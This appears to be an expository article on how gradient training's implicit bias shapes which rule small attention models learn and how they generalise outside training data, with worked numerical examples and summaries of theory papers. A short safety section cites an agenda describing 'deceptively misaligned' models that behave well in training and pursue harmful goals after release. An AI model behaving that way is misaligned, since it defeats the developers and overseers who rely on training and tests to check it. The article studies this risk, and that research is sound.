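# Implicit bias of gradient training in attention models and generalisation outside the training distribution

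## Attention models and training data that fit more than one rule

An attention model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or numbers in a list, and computes its output from a weighted average of them. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, stacks many attention layers with other layers in between. Like any neural network, it has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm changes until the outputs match a set of examples.

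Several rules usually fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on inputs unlike those examples. Which rule a model learns depends partly on implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data just as well. Researchers who study implicit bias in attention models try to work out which rule training arrives at, mostly for very small models. Whether that rule also gives correct answers on unfamiliar inputs is a separate and often harder question.

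### One attention layer

Each token enters the layer as a vector x, a list of numbers that describes it. Another vector, the query z, stands for the place from which the model makes its prediction; in a language model it is usually the last token so far. The computation has four steps:

1. Every token gets a score, x'Wz. The matrix W is the key-query matrix.
2. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights. Token t gets exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
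3. The layer adds up the token vectors, each multiplied by its weight.
4. The output-value matrix V turns this average into one score for each possible answer. The highest score wins.

If the rows of a matrix X are the tokens, the whole layer is V X' softmax(XWz). *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a layer of this form with a more general final step. It also analyses a version closer to practice, which replaces W with the product KQ' of two trained matrices, K and Q.

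Suppose the input is a list of three digits, where each digit is a token described by thirteen entries. One of the first ten entries is 1 to mark which digit it is, one of the last three is 1 to mark its place in the list, and the rest are 0. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) encode identity and position in much the same way in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. If the query is the number 1, then W is a single column of thirteen numbers, and a token's score is the sum of two of them, one for its digit and one for its place.

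Now suppose W's entry for each digit is the digit itself and its entries for the places are 0. On the list 2, 5, 9 the scores are 2, 5 and 9. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 148.4 and 8,103.1, which add up to 8,258.9, so the attention weights are 0.001, 0.018 and 0.981. Suppose also that V copies the ten digit entries of the weighted average and multiplies them by 10. The answer "9" then scores 9.81, "5" scores 0.18, "2" scores 0.01 and the other digits score 0, so the layer outputs 9.

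### Loss and gradient descent

The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. The usual choice is cross-entropy. To compute it, we apply softmax again, this time to the answer scores, to get a probability for each answer, then take minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. In the example, that probability is 0.9995 and the loss is 0.0005. The training loss is the average loss over all training examples.

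Gradient descent computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every parameter, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For W the update is W − η∇L(W), where ∇L(W) contains the slopes and η is the step size. Gradient flow is the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow a smooth curve that can be analysed directly with calculus. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) uses gradient flow to study a layer with separate K and Q.

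Language models learn by next-token prediction. The model sees the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the token that actually follows in the text serves as the label. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example "Yesterday, the weather", which should very likely continue with "was".

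### Sorted lists

Suppose every training list consists of three different digits in increasing order, and the label is the last item. There are 120 such lists. The last item is always the largest, so attention can solve the task by selecting either the last item or the largest.

The W above attends by size. Setting its digit entries to 0 and its entries for the three places to 4, 8 and 12 makes it attend by position instead. On the list 2, 5, 9, the last item then gets weight 0.982 instead of 0.981, and the loss is again 0.0005. The losses differ somewhat on other lists (on 7, 8, 9, the size rule puts only 0.665 of the weight on the 9). But scaling up W and V brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero under either rule, so a low loss is not evidence for one rule over the other.

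On the list 9, 2, 5 the position rule gives 5 and the size rule gives 9.

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it is right on the training distribution, the probability distribution that training examples come from, and wrong outside it. Which of the two rules is the shortcut here depends on whether the designer wanted the last item or the largest, and the sorted lists are consistent with both.

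Even so, the first step of gradient descent favours the position rule. In this example, V stays fixed, every entry of W starts at 0, and the first step has size 0.9 and uses all 120 lists. Each list contributes +2 to each of the two entries for its last item and −1 to each entry for the other two items; the step is the average of these contributions. The place entries become −1, −1 and 2, because every list contributes the same amounts to them. The entry for the digit 9 reaches only 0.6, since just 36 of the lists contain a 9, while the entries for 5 and 2 become −0.05 and −0.275. On the list 9, 2, 5, the scores are therefore −0.4, −1.275 and 1.95, and the 5, which the position rule selects, receives 88% of the attention.

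This is weak evidence of where a long training run would finish. It also depends on all the lists being the same length, because mixed lengths would spread the push over several positions.

Attention models can learn the size rule when the data leave no alternative. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer attention models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, in no particular order. Average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention scores rose steadily with the size of the number, so that each number got about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. Removing the part of the scores that depended on position did not reduce accuracy. But unsorted lists rule out the position rule, so the experiment does not show which rule these models would have learned from sorted lists.

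Kawata and colleagues studied a task whose training data fit two rules. A trigger token occurs twice in a sequence, and the model must reproduce the token that followed its first occurrence. In training, the filler before the first trigger is always as long as the filler between the token to be copied and the second trigger. A model can therefore reach 100% training accuracy either by finding the first trigger and copying the token after it or by copying the token in the middle of the sequence. When the two stretches of filler differ in length, only the first method works.

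The problem was known before researchers studied it in transformers. In a standard example from image classification, most training photographs of cows have grass in the background and most photographs of camels have sand. A classifier may then rely partly on the background, even if the animal's shape identifies it perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that this kind of failure occurs even in simple linear classifiers, where gradient descent gave weight to an unreliable feature although a fully reliable one was available. They traced the effect to particular imbalances in the data and proved that, in the easy tasks they defined, it disappears when those imbalances are removed.

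### Why ordinary generalisation bounds do not help

A typical generalisation bound in statistical learning theory guarantees that, with high probability, a model's average loss on new data exceeds its training loss by no more than a certain amount, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. This guarantee covers only fresh draws from the training distribution. In their bound for deep transformers, Kong and colleagues assume that test documents come from the same distribution as the training documents. The simplest bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also applies to independent, identically distributed data.

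Such a guarantee holds for the sorted lists but is useless for predicting how a model handles unsorted ones. The list 9, 2, 5 has probability zero under the training distribution, so a model's answer to it does not affect the average that the theorem bounds. Both rules have perfect expected accuracy under that distribution, so even an infinite supply of sorted lists would not distinguish them.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made this argument for language models and backed it with an experiment. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. When given prompts that already broke the second rule, the model still balanced the counts in 43.7% of its completions, compared with zero for an untrained model. Two further models, which received additional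 helpful or harmful training signals, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts.

That comparison is good evidence that test loss does not determine behaviour outside the training distribution, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, which covers every preference among solutions, whether it comes from the architecture, the data order, explicit penalties or the training algorithm. The experiment does not separate these sources.

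*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how reliably noisy numerical data can distinguish two candidate processes. Suppose the processes typically differ by ε inside the training region, and there are n observations with noise of size σ. For any test that uses only those observations, the probability of a correct identification is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) for at least one of the two processes, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 10,000 observations and a difference a thousandth the size of the noise, this limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. Cross-validation, which checks a model on examples held back from training, has the same limit if those examples come from the same region.

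### Kinds of out-of-distribution input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are ones the training distribution never or almost never produces. The term covers quite different situations, and a model can handle one and fail at another.

| Kind | What is new | Example for the sorted-list task |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out regions | Values from a range absent in training | Training lists hold measurements between 0 and 1, the test list measurements between 2 and 3 |
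| Rearranged sequences | Familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order | 9, 2, 5 |
| Unseen symbols | A token that no training example contains | 1, 3, 7, when no training list has a 7 |
| New combinations | Familiar parts that never occurred together | A list with both a 3 and an 8, when training lists had one or the other |
| New tasks | Solved examples in the prompt that follow a new rule | The prompt shows lists labelled with their smallest item |
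| Greater length | More tokens than any training sequence | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 |

If the designer wanted the largest item, the position rule fails on 9, 2, 5. On 1, 3, 7 it does better than the size rule, at least in terms of attention. Training never moved W's entry for the digit 7 away from zero, so a model that attends by size attends to the 3, while one that attends by position attends to the 7. On the list of five, the position rule picks the third item, 4, which is neither the last nor the largest, because the entries for the fourth and fifth places are still at zero.

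Held-out regions are the simplest case to picture. Aguilar and colleagues trained a small network on the sine function between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% there and 156% between π and 3π. When they gave the same kind of network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both regions. One of those inputs was the target itself, which made the task much easier, but the result shows how much the form of the input can affect error outside the training region.

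The new-task case concerns in-context learning, in which a model solves a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that, for a simplified attention layer, success on tasks with zero probability in training depends on how varied the training tasks were. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the out-of-distribution error of a single softmax layer.

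*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets a strict standard for length generalisation. It counts a task as solved up to size n only if one trained model exceeds 90% normalised accuracy at every size up to n. The clearest reason to distinguish length generalisation from other kinds comes from *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, where models that learned to find shortest paths did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on longer problems.

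### The interest for AI safety

The sorted-list problem is more serious for safety researchers, because a model can behave well throughout training and testing while following a rule that its developers did not intend. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere", and holds that inductive biases govern which of them a model learns. Its worst case is a "deceptively misaligned" model, which is indistinguishable from an aligned model in training and pursues harmful goals after release. The agenda calls for work on which optimisers and architectures make helpful or deceptive behaviour more likely, and for toy settings in which theory could predict a failure in advance. AISI also lists learning theory among the fields of the first 60 projects in its £27m Alignment Project.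 It is doubtful that results about attention weights can explain deceptive behaviour. In a forum discussion of the research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a commenter objected that inductive bias usually refers to something at "a much lower level of abstraction" than scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. The agenda's author agreed, and avoids the term for that reason, but expects any account of such traits to be consistent with the theories that explain simpler cases. This is a modest and reasonable claim. No one has yet derived a trait like deception from the biases of gradient descent, and a theory that aims to do so should first be able to predict a model's answer to 9, 2, 5.

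## What implicit bias is, and how it could explain generalisation

Implicit bias is called implicit because no term in the loss favours the solutions that training tends to reach. The bias can depend on the initial weights, the step size and when training stops.

Explicit regularisation, by contrast, is a penalty that the designer adds to the loss, for instance one on large weights. The architecture also has an influence, because it determines which functions the parameters can express and can make some much easier to express than others. The term inductive bias covers all of these influences. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, divides inductive biases into restrictions, which rule solutions out, and soft preferences, which only rank them. A convolutional network has a restriction built in, since its layers must treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears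 in an image. A vision transformer has no such constraint, yet Wilson notes that after training it can respond to shifted images more consistently than a convolutional network does.

### One training example and two weights

The smallest useful case is a linear model with two weights and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with label y = 5. The model predicts w·x = w₁ + 2w₂, and the loss is ½(w·x − 5)². Every w on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (3, 1). On the new input (2, −1), these three weight vectors predict 0, 10 and 5.

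The gradient of the loss is (w·x − 5)x, so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with step size 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2).

The direction (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), so no step changes the weight along it. If training starts at (2, −1) instead of zero, it ends at (3, 1), and if it starts at (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0). In all three runs, training leaves the prediction for the input (2, −1) unchanged, so that prediction depends only on the starting point.

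The same holds for linear regression with any number of weights. Training ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting point, as Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm. For a similar reason, W's entry for the digit 7 stayed at zero when no sorted list contained a 7.

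By contrast, adding an explicit penalty ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss moves the minimum to 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). Training reaches this minimum wherever it starts, because the penalty shrinks the component of the weights along (2, −1) to zero. With λ = 0.1, the result is about (0.98, 1.96).

Stopping gradient descent early can have the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. Stopping after the first step from zero leaves the weights at (0.5, 1), exactly where a penalty with λ = 5 would put them. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this kind of match to estimate the penalty implicit in a training method. They treat the trained weights as the minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty, so the slopes of the two must cancel there. At (0.5, 1), the slopes of the loss are −2.5 and −5 and those of the penalty are 0.5λ and λ, which gives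 λ = 5. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the known effect of early stopping and estimated the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in deep nonlinear networks. They caution that even if the slopes match closely, the estimated penalty might not reproduce the trained model.

The implicit bias also depends on how the model is parametrised. Suppose each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and gradient flow trains u and v from equal starting values. The model can still represent every w. But according to results that Vardi reports, very small starting values lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5), while very large ones again lead to the solution with the smallest norm, (1, 2). On the input (2, −1), these solutions predict −2.5 and 0 respectively. A description of gradient descent's bias is therefore imprecise unless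 it specifies the parametrisation and the starting values.

In these examples, a simple function of the weights, such as their norm, describes the bias completely, because training ends at the zero-loss solution where that function is smallest. Such a function doesn't always exist. Vardi describes a proof that there is none for a single neuron with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative outputs with zero. The norm still roughly describes the bias in that case, since training from zero ends at a solution whose norm is at most twice the smallest possible for zero loss.

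### Classification and the maximum margin

With cross-entropy, no finite weights bring the loss all the way to zero, so there is no final solution to describe. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead in a linear classifier with two classes. They assume separable data, meaning that some w gives every example of one class a positive score w·x and every example of the other a negative score. Flipping the sign of all inputs in the negative class makes a correct answer always mean w·xₙ > 0. Then, from any starting point and with any small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

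w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded.

The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction tends to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest training example among all boundaries through the origin that separate the classes. The direction tends to ŵ because, once the scores are large, an example with score s contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ˢ, so the examples with the smallest scores dominate. In the limit, the direction of the weights is a combination of only those few examples.

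The direction approaches this limit extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and its limit has generally fallen only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

Suppose the only training input is (1, 2), and it belongs to the positive class. The maximum-margin separator classifies the new input (3, 1), which is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1), as positive. Gradient flow starting at (−2, 1) initially gives (3, 1) a score of −5 and takes about 30 units of training time to make it positive. Starting at (−4, 2), it takes about 4,400 units, and by then the training loss has fallen to 0.00005. The score of (2, −1) never changes from either start. Under the theorem, the direction the weights converge to does not depend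 on the starting point, but an input at right angles to every training example still keeps its initial score.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 400th and the 4,000th pass through the data, training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theorem would lead us to expect this rise, because as the weights grow, the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers. The experiment is only an illustration, though, as the theorem does not cover training a whole network of this kind.

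The result also depends on the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) proved it for a large family of losses that fall off faster than any polynomial, and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails. With the exponential loss, they sped up convergence to a rate of log t/√t by increasing the step size as the gradient shrank.

The known results for nonlinear networks are weaker, and most require that multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Vardi explains that in such networks, gradient flow that reaches a low enough loss moves towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though that point may not even be a local optimum. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally lack this scaling property,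 and their bias was poorly understood when Vardi wrote. Transformers have residual connections, and attention requires separate margin theorems.

### From a bias to right answers

To explain generalisation outside the training distribution by implicit bias, one needs four premises:

1. Many solutions fit the training data.
2. Gradient training reaches a particular kind of solution among them.
3. Solutions of that kind have some property S.
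4. Property S gives right answers on the out-of-distribution inputs in question.

In the two-weight example, the weights that fit the training example form a line, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches the point on that line with the smallest norm. Property S here is that the model predicts zero for any input at right angles to the training input. This explains generalisation to those inputs only if zero is the correct answer for them.

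It is usually easy to show that many solutions fit the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained image classifiers of various widths on up to a few dozen images. When they trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead, it fitted the data perfectly and generalised much better, so there were good weights that training on the small sets had not found. It is less obvious that many solutions fit when a language model sees most documents once and never reaches the lowest possible loss, but the sorted lists show that several rules can fit even an infinite supply of training data.

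Proofs that gradient training reaches a particular kind of solution are generally limited to simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks, as Rudoler and colleagues point out. Many also describe only the limit of endless training. In a family of linear networks that Vardi discusses, the scale of the starting weights can still determine the kind of solution even when the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰. There is also some direct experimental evidence. Peleg and Hein took randomly drawn networks that already classified every training image correctly and trained them further with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples at a time. Test accuracy rose in almost all cases, so training moved these networks in a consistent way among solutions that all fit the training data.

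Property S must describe the model's answers, whereas most of the theorems describe its parameters. A result about the parameters of a linear model translates immediately into one about its answers. This is harder in a deep network, because many parameter settings compute the same function and it is often unclear what a small norm or a large margin in parameter space implies about that function.

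Whether S gives right answers depends on the task, so no theorem about training alone can settle it. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero is right about (2, −1) if the true rule is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The same training data also fit the rule "five times the first entry", and if that is the true rule, the right answer is 10 and the same training run is wrong. For new examples from the training distribution, standard bounds do guarantee a low expected error for linear classifiers with a large enough margin. Outside that distribution, one has to assume something about the new inputs and their correct answers, and then check S against that assumption.

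Even if all four premises are true, implicit bias may not explain the success. Perhaps nearly every solution that fits the training data has property S, in which case almost any training algorithm would have done as well.

### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that, among the weight settings of a neural network that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Under this volume hypothesis, an algorithm only has to find a typical solution to generalise well. They tested the hypothesis with "guess and check", a gradient-free method that repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With very few training examples, where guessing takes the least computation, it reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

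The usual argument for the volume hypothesis is that many weight settings compute the same function, and that simple functions have vastly more settings than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that if a single random draw of the weights computes the target function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. It is in effect selecting from about 1/p functions, so the number of training examples it needs grows only with log(1/p).

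Wilson presents a bound of the same form. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, the expected error rate of h exceeds its training error rate by at most

√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a function that has a prior probability of one in a million and makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, this limits the expected error to about 9%, with 95% confidence. Neither the number of parameters nor the training algorithm appears in the formula. But like the earlier bounds, it covers only new examples from the training distribution.

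In the sorted-list example, the two rules have very different volumes. Suppose W has only its three place entries, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In one draw out of three, the last place has the highest score, and the model attends most to the correct item on every training list. Now suppose W has only its ten digit entries, drawn the same way. To attend most to the correct item on every list, the model needs scores that rise with the digits, except that 0 and 1 may swap because neither is ever the largest of three different digits. This happens in about one draw out of 1.8 million. Random guessing therefore favours the position rule, as the first step of gradient descent did, so we could not tell which of the two explanations is correct from finding that a trained model attends by position.

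In the two-weight example, the two procedures can give identical results. Suppose we draw the weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction, and keep only draws on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. This selection leaves their spread along (2, −1) unchanged. Gradient descent started from a random draw from the same normal distribution also leaves the component along (2, −1) unchanged, so its solutions have the same distribution. In this case, the choice to start at or near zero singles out (1, 2).

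### Width, depth and the amount of data

Peleg and Hein found a flaw in the evidence for the volume hypothesis. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the loss tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 training images of handwritten 0s and 7s and 2,000 networks for each method. Guessing weights at random averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. SGD averaged 83.6% from the original starting weights and 96.3% from properly scaled ones. Rescaling the weights made no difference to guessing. Making the networks wider improved SGD and did little for guessing, while making them deeper reduced the accuracy of guessing and either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged.

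In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that width and depth have opposite effects on guessing in a simpler model. The model is a product of d weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them, and the task is to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. They tested it on measurements at right angles to all the training measurements, much like the input (2, −1) above.

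Guess and check generalises worse as width grows. With an odd activation function, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), or with no activation function, the chance that a random fit generalises well approaches the chance for a random draw that ignores the data. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the difference shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the width. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent normal variables, so matching the training measurements gives no information about the others. Gradient descent avoids this problem at least for two linear layers with a small random start and suitable measurements, where an earlier theorem guarantees good generalisation. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

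Guessing generalises better as the depth d increases. In a linear network, if the measurements are suitable and the product of the random matrices is rescaled to a fixed size, the chance that a random fit generalises badly falls as 1/d. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so generalisation again depends on the bias matching the task.

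Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth that Alexander and colleagues tried, though less well with one nonlinear function that the theorems do not cover. The benefit of depth seems to conflict with Peleg and Hein's results for image classifiers, but they trained those classifiers on very little data and did not claim that depth is harmful in general.

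The most favourable evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from physicists' simulation methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that typical weights with low training loss generally performed better on test data than weights from SGD, especially in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues had used much more training data than Peleg and Hein, so they tested training sets of intermediate size. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy. A setting chosen at random from those that fit would almost always have close to the most common accuracy. The table compares that accuracy with the accuracy from full-batch gradient training for their basic network. MNIST contains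 images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Data set | Training images | Random guessing | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

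Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This is plausible and would reconcile the earlier findings, but the gap had not closed at 600 images for any of their networks. For a deeper network on MNIST, it widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The gradient training also used Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, which did not reach the maximum-margin separator in an example by Soudry and colleagues. It is unknown how far the trend continues in large networks with ordinary weights.

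Gradient training can also find solutions that generalise worse than a typical solution. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it begins to generalise. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that gradient-based optimisers can trap such networks in solutions that do not generalise, and that typical solutions have a larger advantage in this setting than in the earlier work.

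The image experiments all tested on images of the same kind as the training images. To explain generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, the volume hypothesis also needs a premise about the task. Pakman and colleagues observe that a training set alone does not determine which solutions generalise well, because that depends on the target and the test inputs. In the sorted-list example, the position rule takes up far more volume than the size rule, but it may not be the rule the designer intended.

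## Margin maximisation: why trained attention settles on single tokens

The margin theorem for linear classifiers has a counterpart for attention that concerns separating tokens within a sequence instead of examples from different classes. Tarzanagh and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the key-query matrix W grows towards infinity in the direction that best separates one token in each training sequence from all the others. In the limit, that token receives all the attention.

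### The optimal token and the direction of W

The main results concern a single attention layer and two labels, Y = 1 and Y = −1. Training changes only W, and the rest of the model is a fixed linear head, the vector v. The output is the attention-weighted average of v'x over the tokens, and its sign is the predicted label.

Each token x has a token score, γ = Y·v'x, which measures how far that token alone would push the output towards the right label. A separate attention score, x'Wz, determines how much weight the token gets. The optimal token is the one with the highest token score.

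Y times the output is a weighted average of the token scores, so it reaches its maximum only when the token with the highest score, the optimal token, has all the weight. Any loss that falls as Y times the output rises is therefore lowest at that point. But softmax gives every token some weight as long as W is finite, so the loss never reaches its lower limit and can approach it only as W grows without bound.

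To find the direction of growth, suppose W = cU, where U has norm 1 and c increases. The weight of a wrong token, relative to the optimal one, is exp(−c × gap), where the gap is the difference between their attention scores under U. Once c is large, the smallest gap accounts for nearly all of the remaining excess loss. The best direction is therefore the one whose smallest gap is largest, which is also the direction of the solution to this problem:

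minimise ‖W‖_F subject to (x_opt − x_t)'Wz ≥ 1 for every non-optimal token t in every training sequence.

Here ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The problem has the form of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding maximum-margin separators, and Tarzanagh and colleagues call it Att-SVM.

The maximum-margin result for linear classifiers depends on how fast the loss falls off. In attention, softmax supplies an exponential whatever the loss, so *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on a simpler model, could allow even a loss that decreases linearly. A linear transformer has no softmax, and with one trainable matrix its output is linear in that matrix, so *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies the theorem for linear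 classifiers directly.

The result also requires the tokens to be separable, meaning that some W satisfies all the constraints. For almost all data sets, this holds whichever token we designate as the right one in each sequence, provided that the number of entries in each token vector is at least the number of training sequences and at least the number of tokens per sequence minus one. With that many entries, a layer's ability to select the designated tokens is therefore no evidence that they have anything in common.

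### A two-by-two example

Suppose one training sequence has the query z = (1, 0), the right token (1, 0) and the wrong token (0, 1). With the head v = (1, 0) and the label Y = 1, the right token's score is 1 and the wrong token's score is 0.

The difference between the tokens is (1, −1), and Wz is the first column of W. The constraint says that the top entry of this column must exceed the bottom entry by at least 1. The smallest such matrix splits the difference equally and leaves the second column at zero:

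W = ½ [[1, 0], [−1, 0]].

The attention scores are ½ for the right token and −½ for the wrong one. If training starts from W = 0, every gradient step is a positive multiple of this matrix, so training only increases its scale c. The table gives the attention weights and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Y × output)).

| Scale c | Weight on right token | Weight on wrong token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
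| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

The loss stops near 0.313 because the head is fixed and cannot scale up the output. With a fixed step size, c grows only roughly logarithmically in the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶜ.

### New queries and new tokens

If the trained layer receives the query (0, 1), both tokens score 0 because the second column of W is zero, so each gets half of the attention at every scale. The query (−1, 0) reverses the scores, and the layer selects the wrong token.

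This follows from a general lemma by Tarzanagh and colleagues that the rows of the Att-SVM solution lie in the span of the training queries. In the example, both rows are multiples of (1, 0). The solution therefore gives zero attention scores for any query at right angles to all the training queries.

A trained matrix may also keep part of its starting value. As in the two-weight linear model, no gradient step changes Wz for a query z at right angles to all the training queries. If W had started with a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, the query (0, 1) would put 88% of the attention on the token (0, 1) however long training lasted.

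A token not seen in training can take most of the attention from the right token. For the query (1, 0), a token (x₁, x₂) scores c(x₁ − x₂)/2. A new token (3, 0) therefore scores 1.5c, which is c more than the trained right token, which in turn scores c more than the wrong one. If all three appear together, the new token gets 67% of the attention at c = 1 and more than 99.99% at c = 10.

Whether (3, 0) is a good choice depends on the task, but it is at least good for this head, which gives it a token score of 3. The token (0, −5) has a token score of 0 but an attention score of 2.5c. When it is added to the two training tokens, it gets 84% of the attention at c = 1, and the output drops from 0.73 to 0.11. The head affects the Att-SVM solution only by determining which training tokens are optimal, so W may rank tokens outside the training data differently from the head, and further training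 makes this mismatch worse.

The identity matrix also satisfies the constraint. It scores each token by its dot product with the query, so it would select (0, 1) for the query (0, 1), but its norm is 1.41, twice that of the solution. The layer needs more varied data to learn this matching from the margin alone. If we add a second training sequence with the query (0, 1), the right token (0, 1) and the wrong token (1, 0), the solution becomes ½ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which selects the matching token for both queries.

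### When training settles on a worse token

The argument about directions applies to the W with the lowest loss among all matrices up to a given norm, as that norm grows. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it can end up at a different W.

Suppose each token has two entries. Its attention score is the first entry times a single trainable weight w, and the head reads only the second entry. The tokens are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), again with Y = 1. Gradient flow from w = 0 sends w to minus infinity, which selects the optimal token, (−1, 1). But if w starts above about 1.005, it goes to plus infinity, and attention settles on (1, 0.5). At w = 2, for example, the optimal token gets only 1.6% of the attention. Increasing w takes a little of that away but moves more attention from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), so the loss falls overall.

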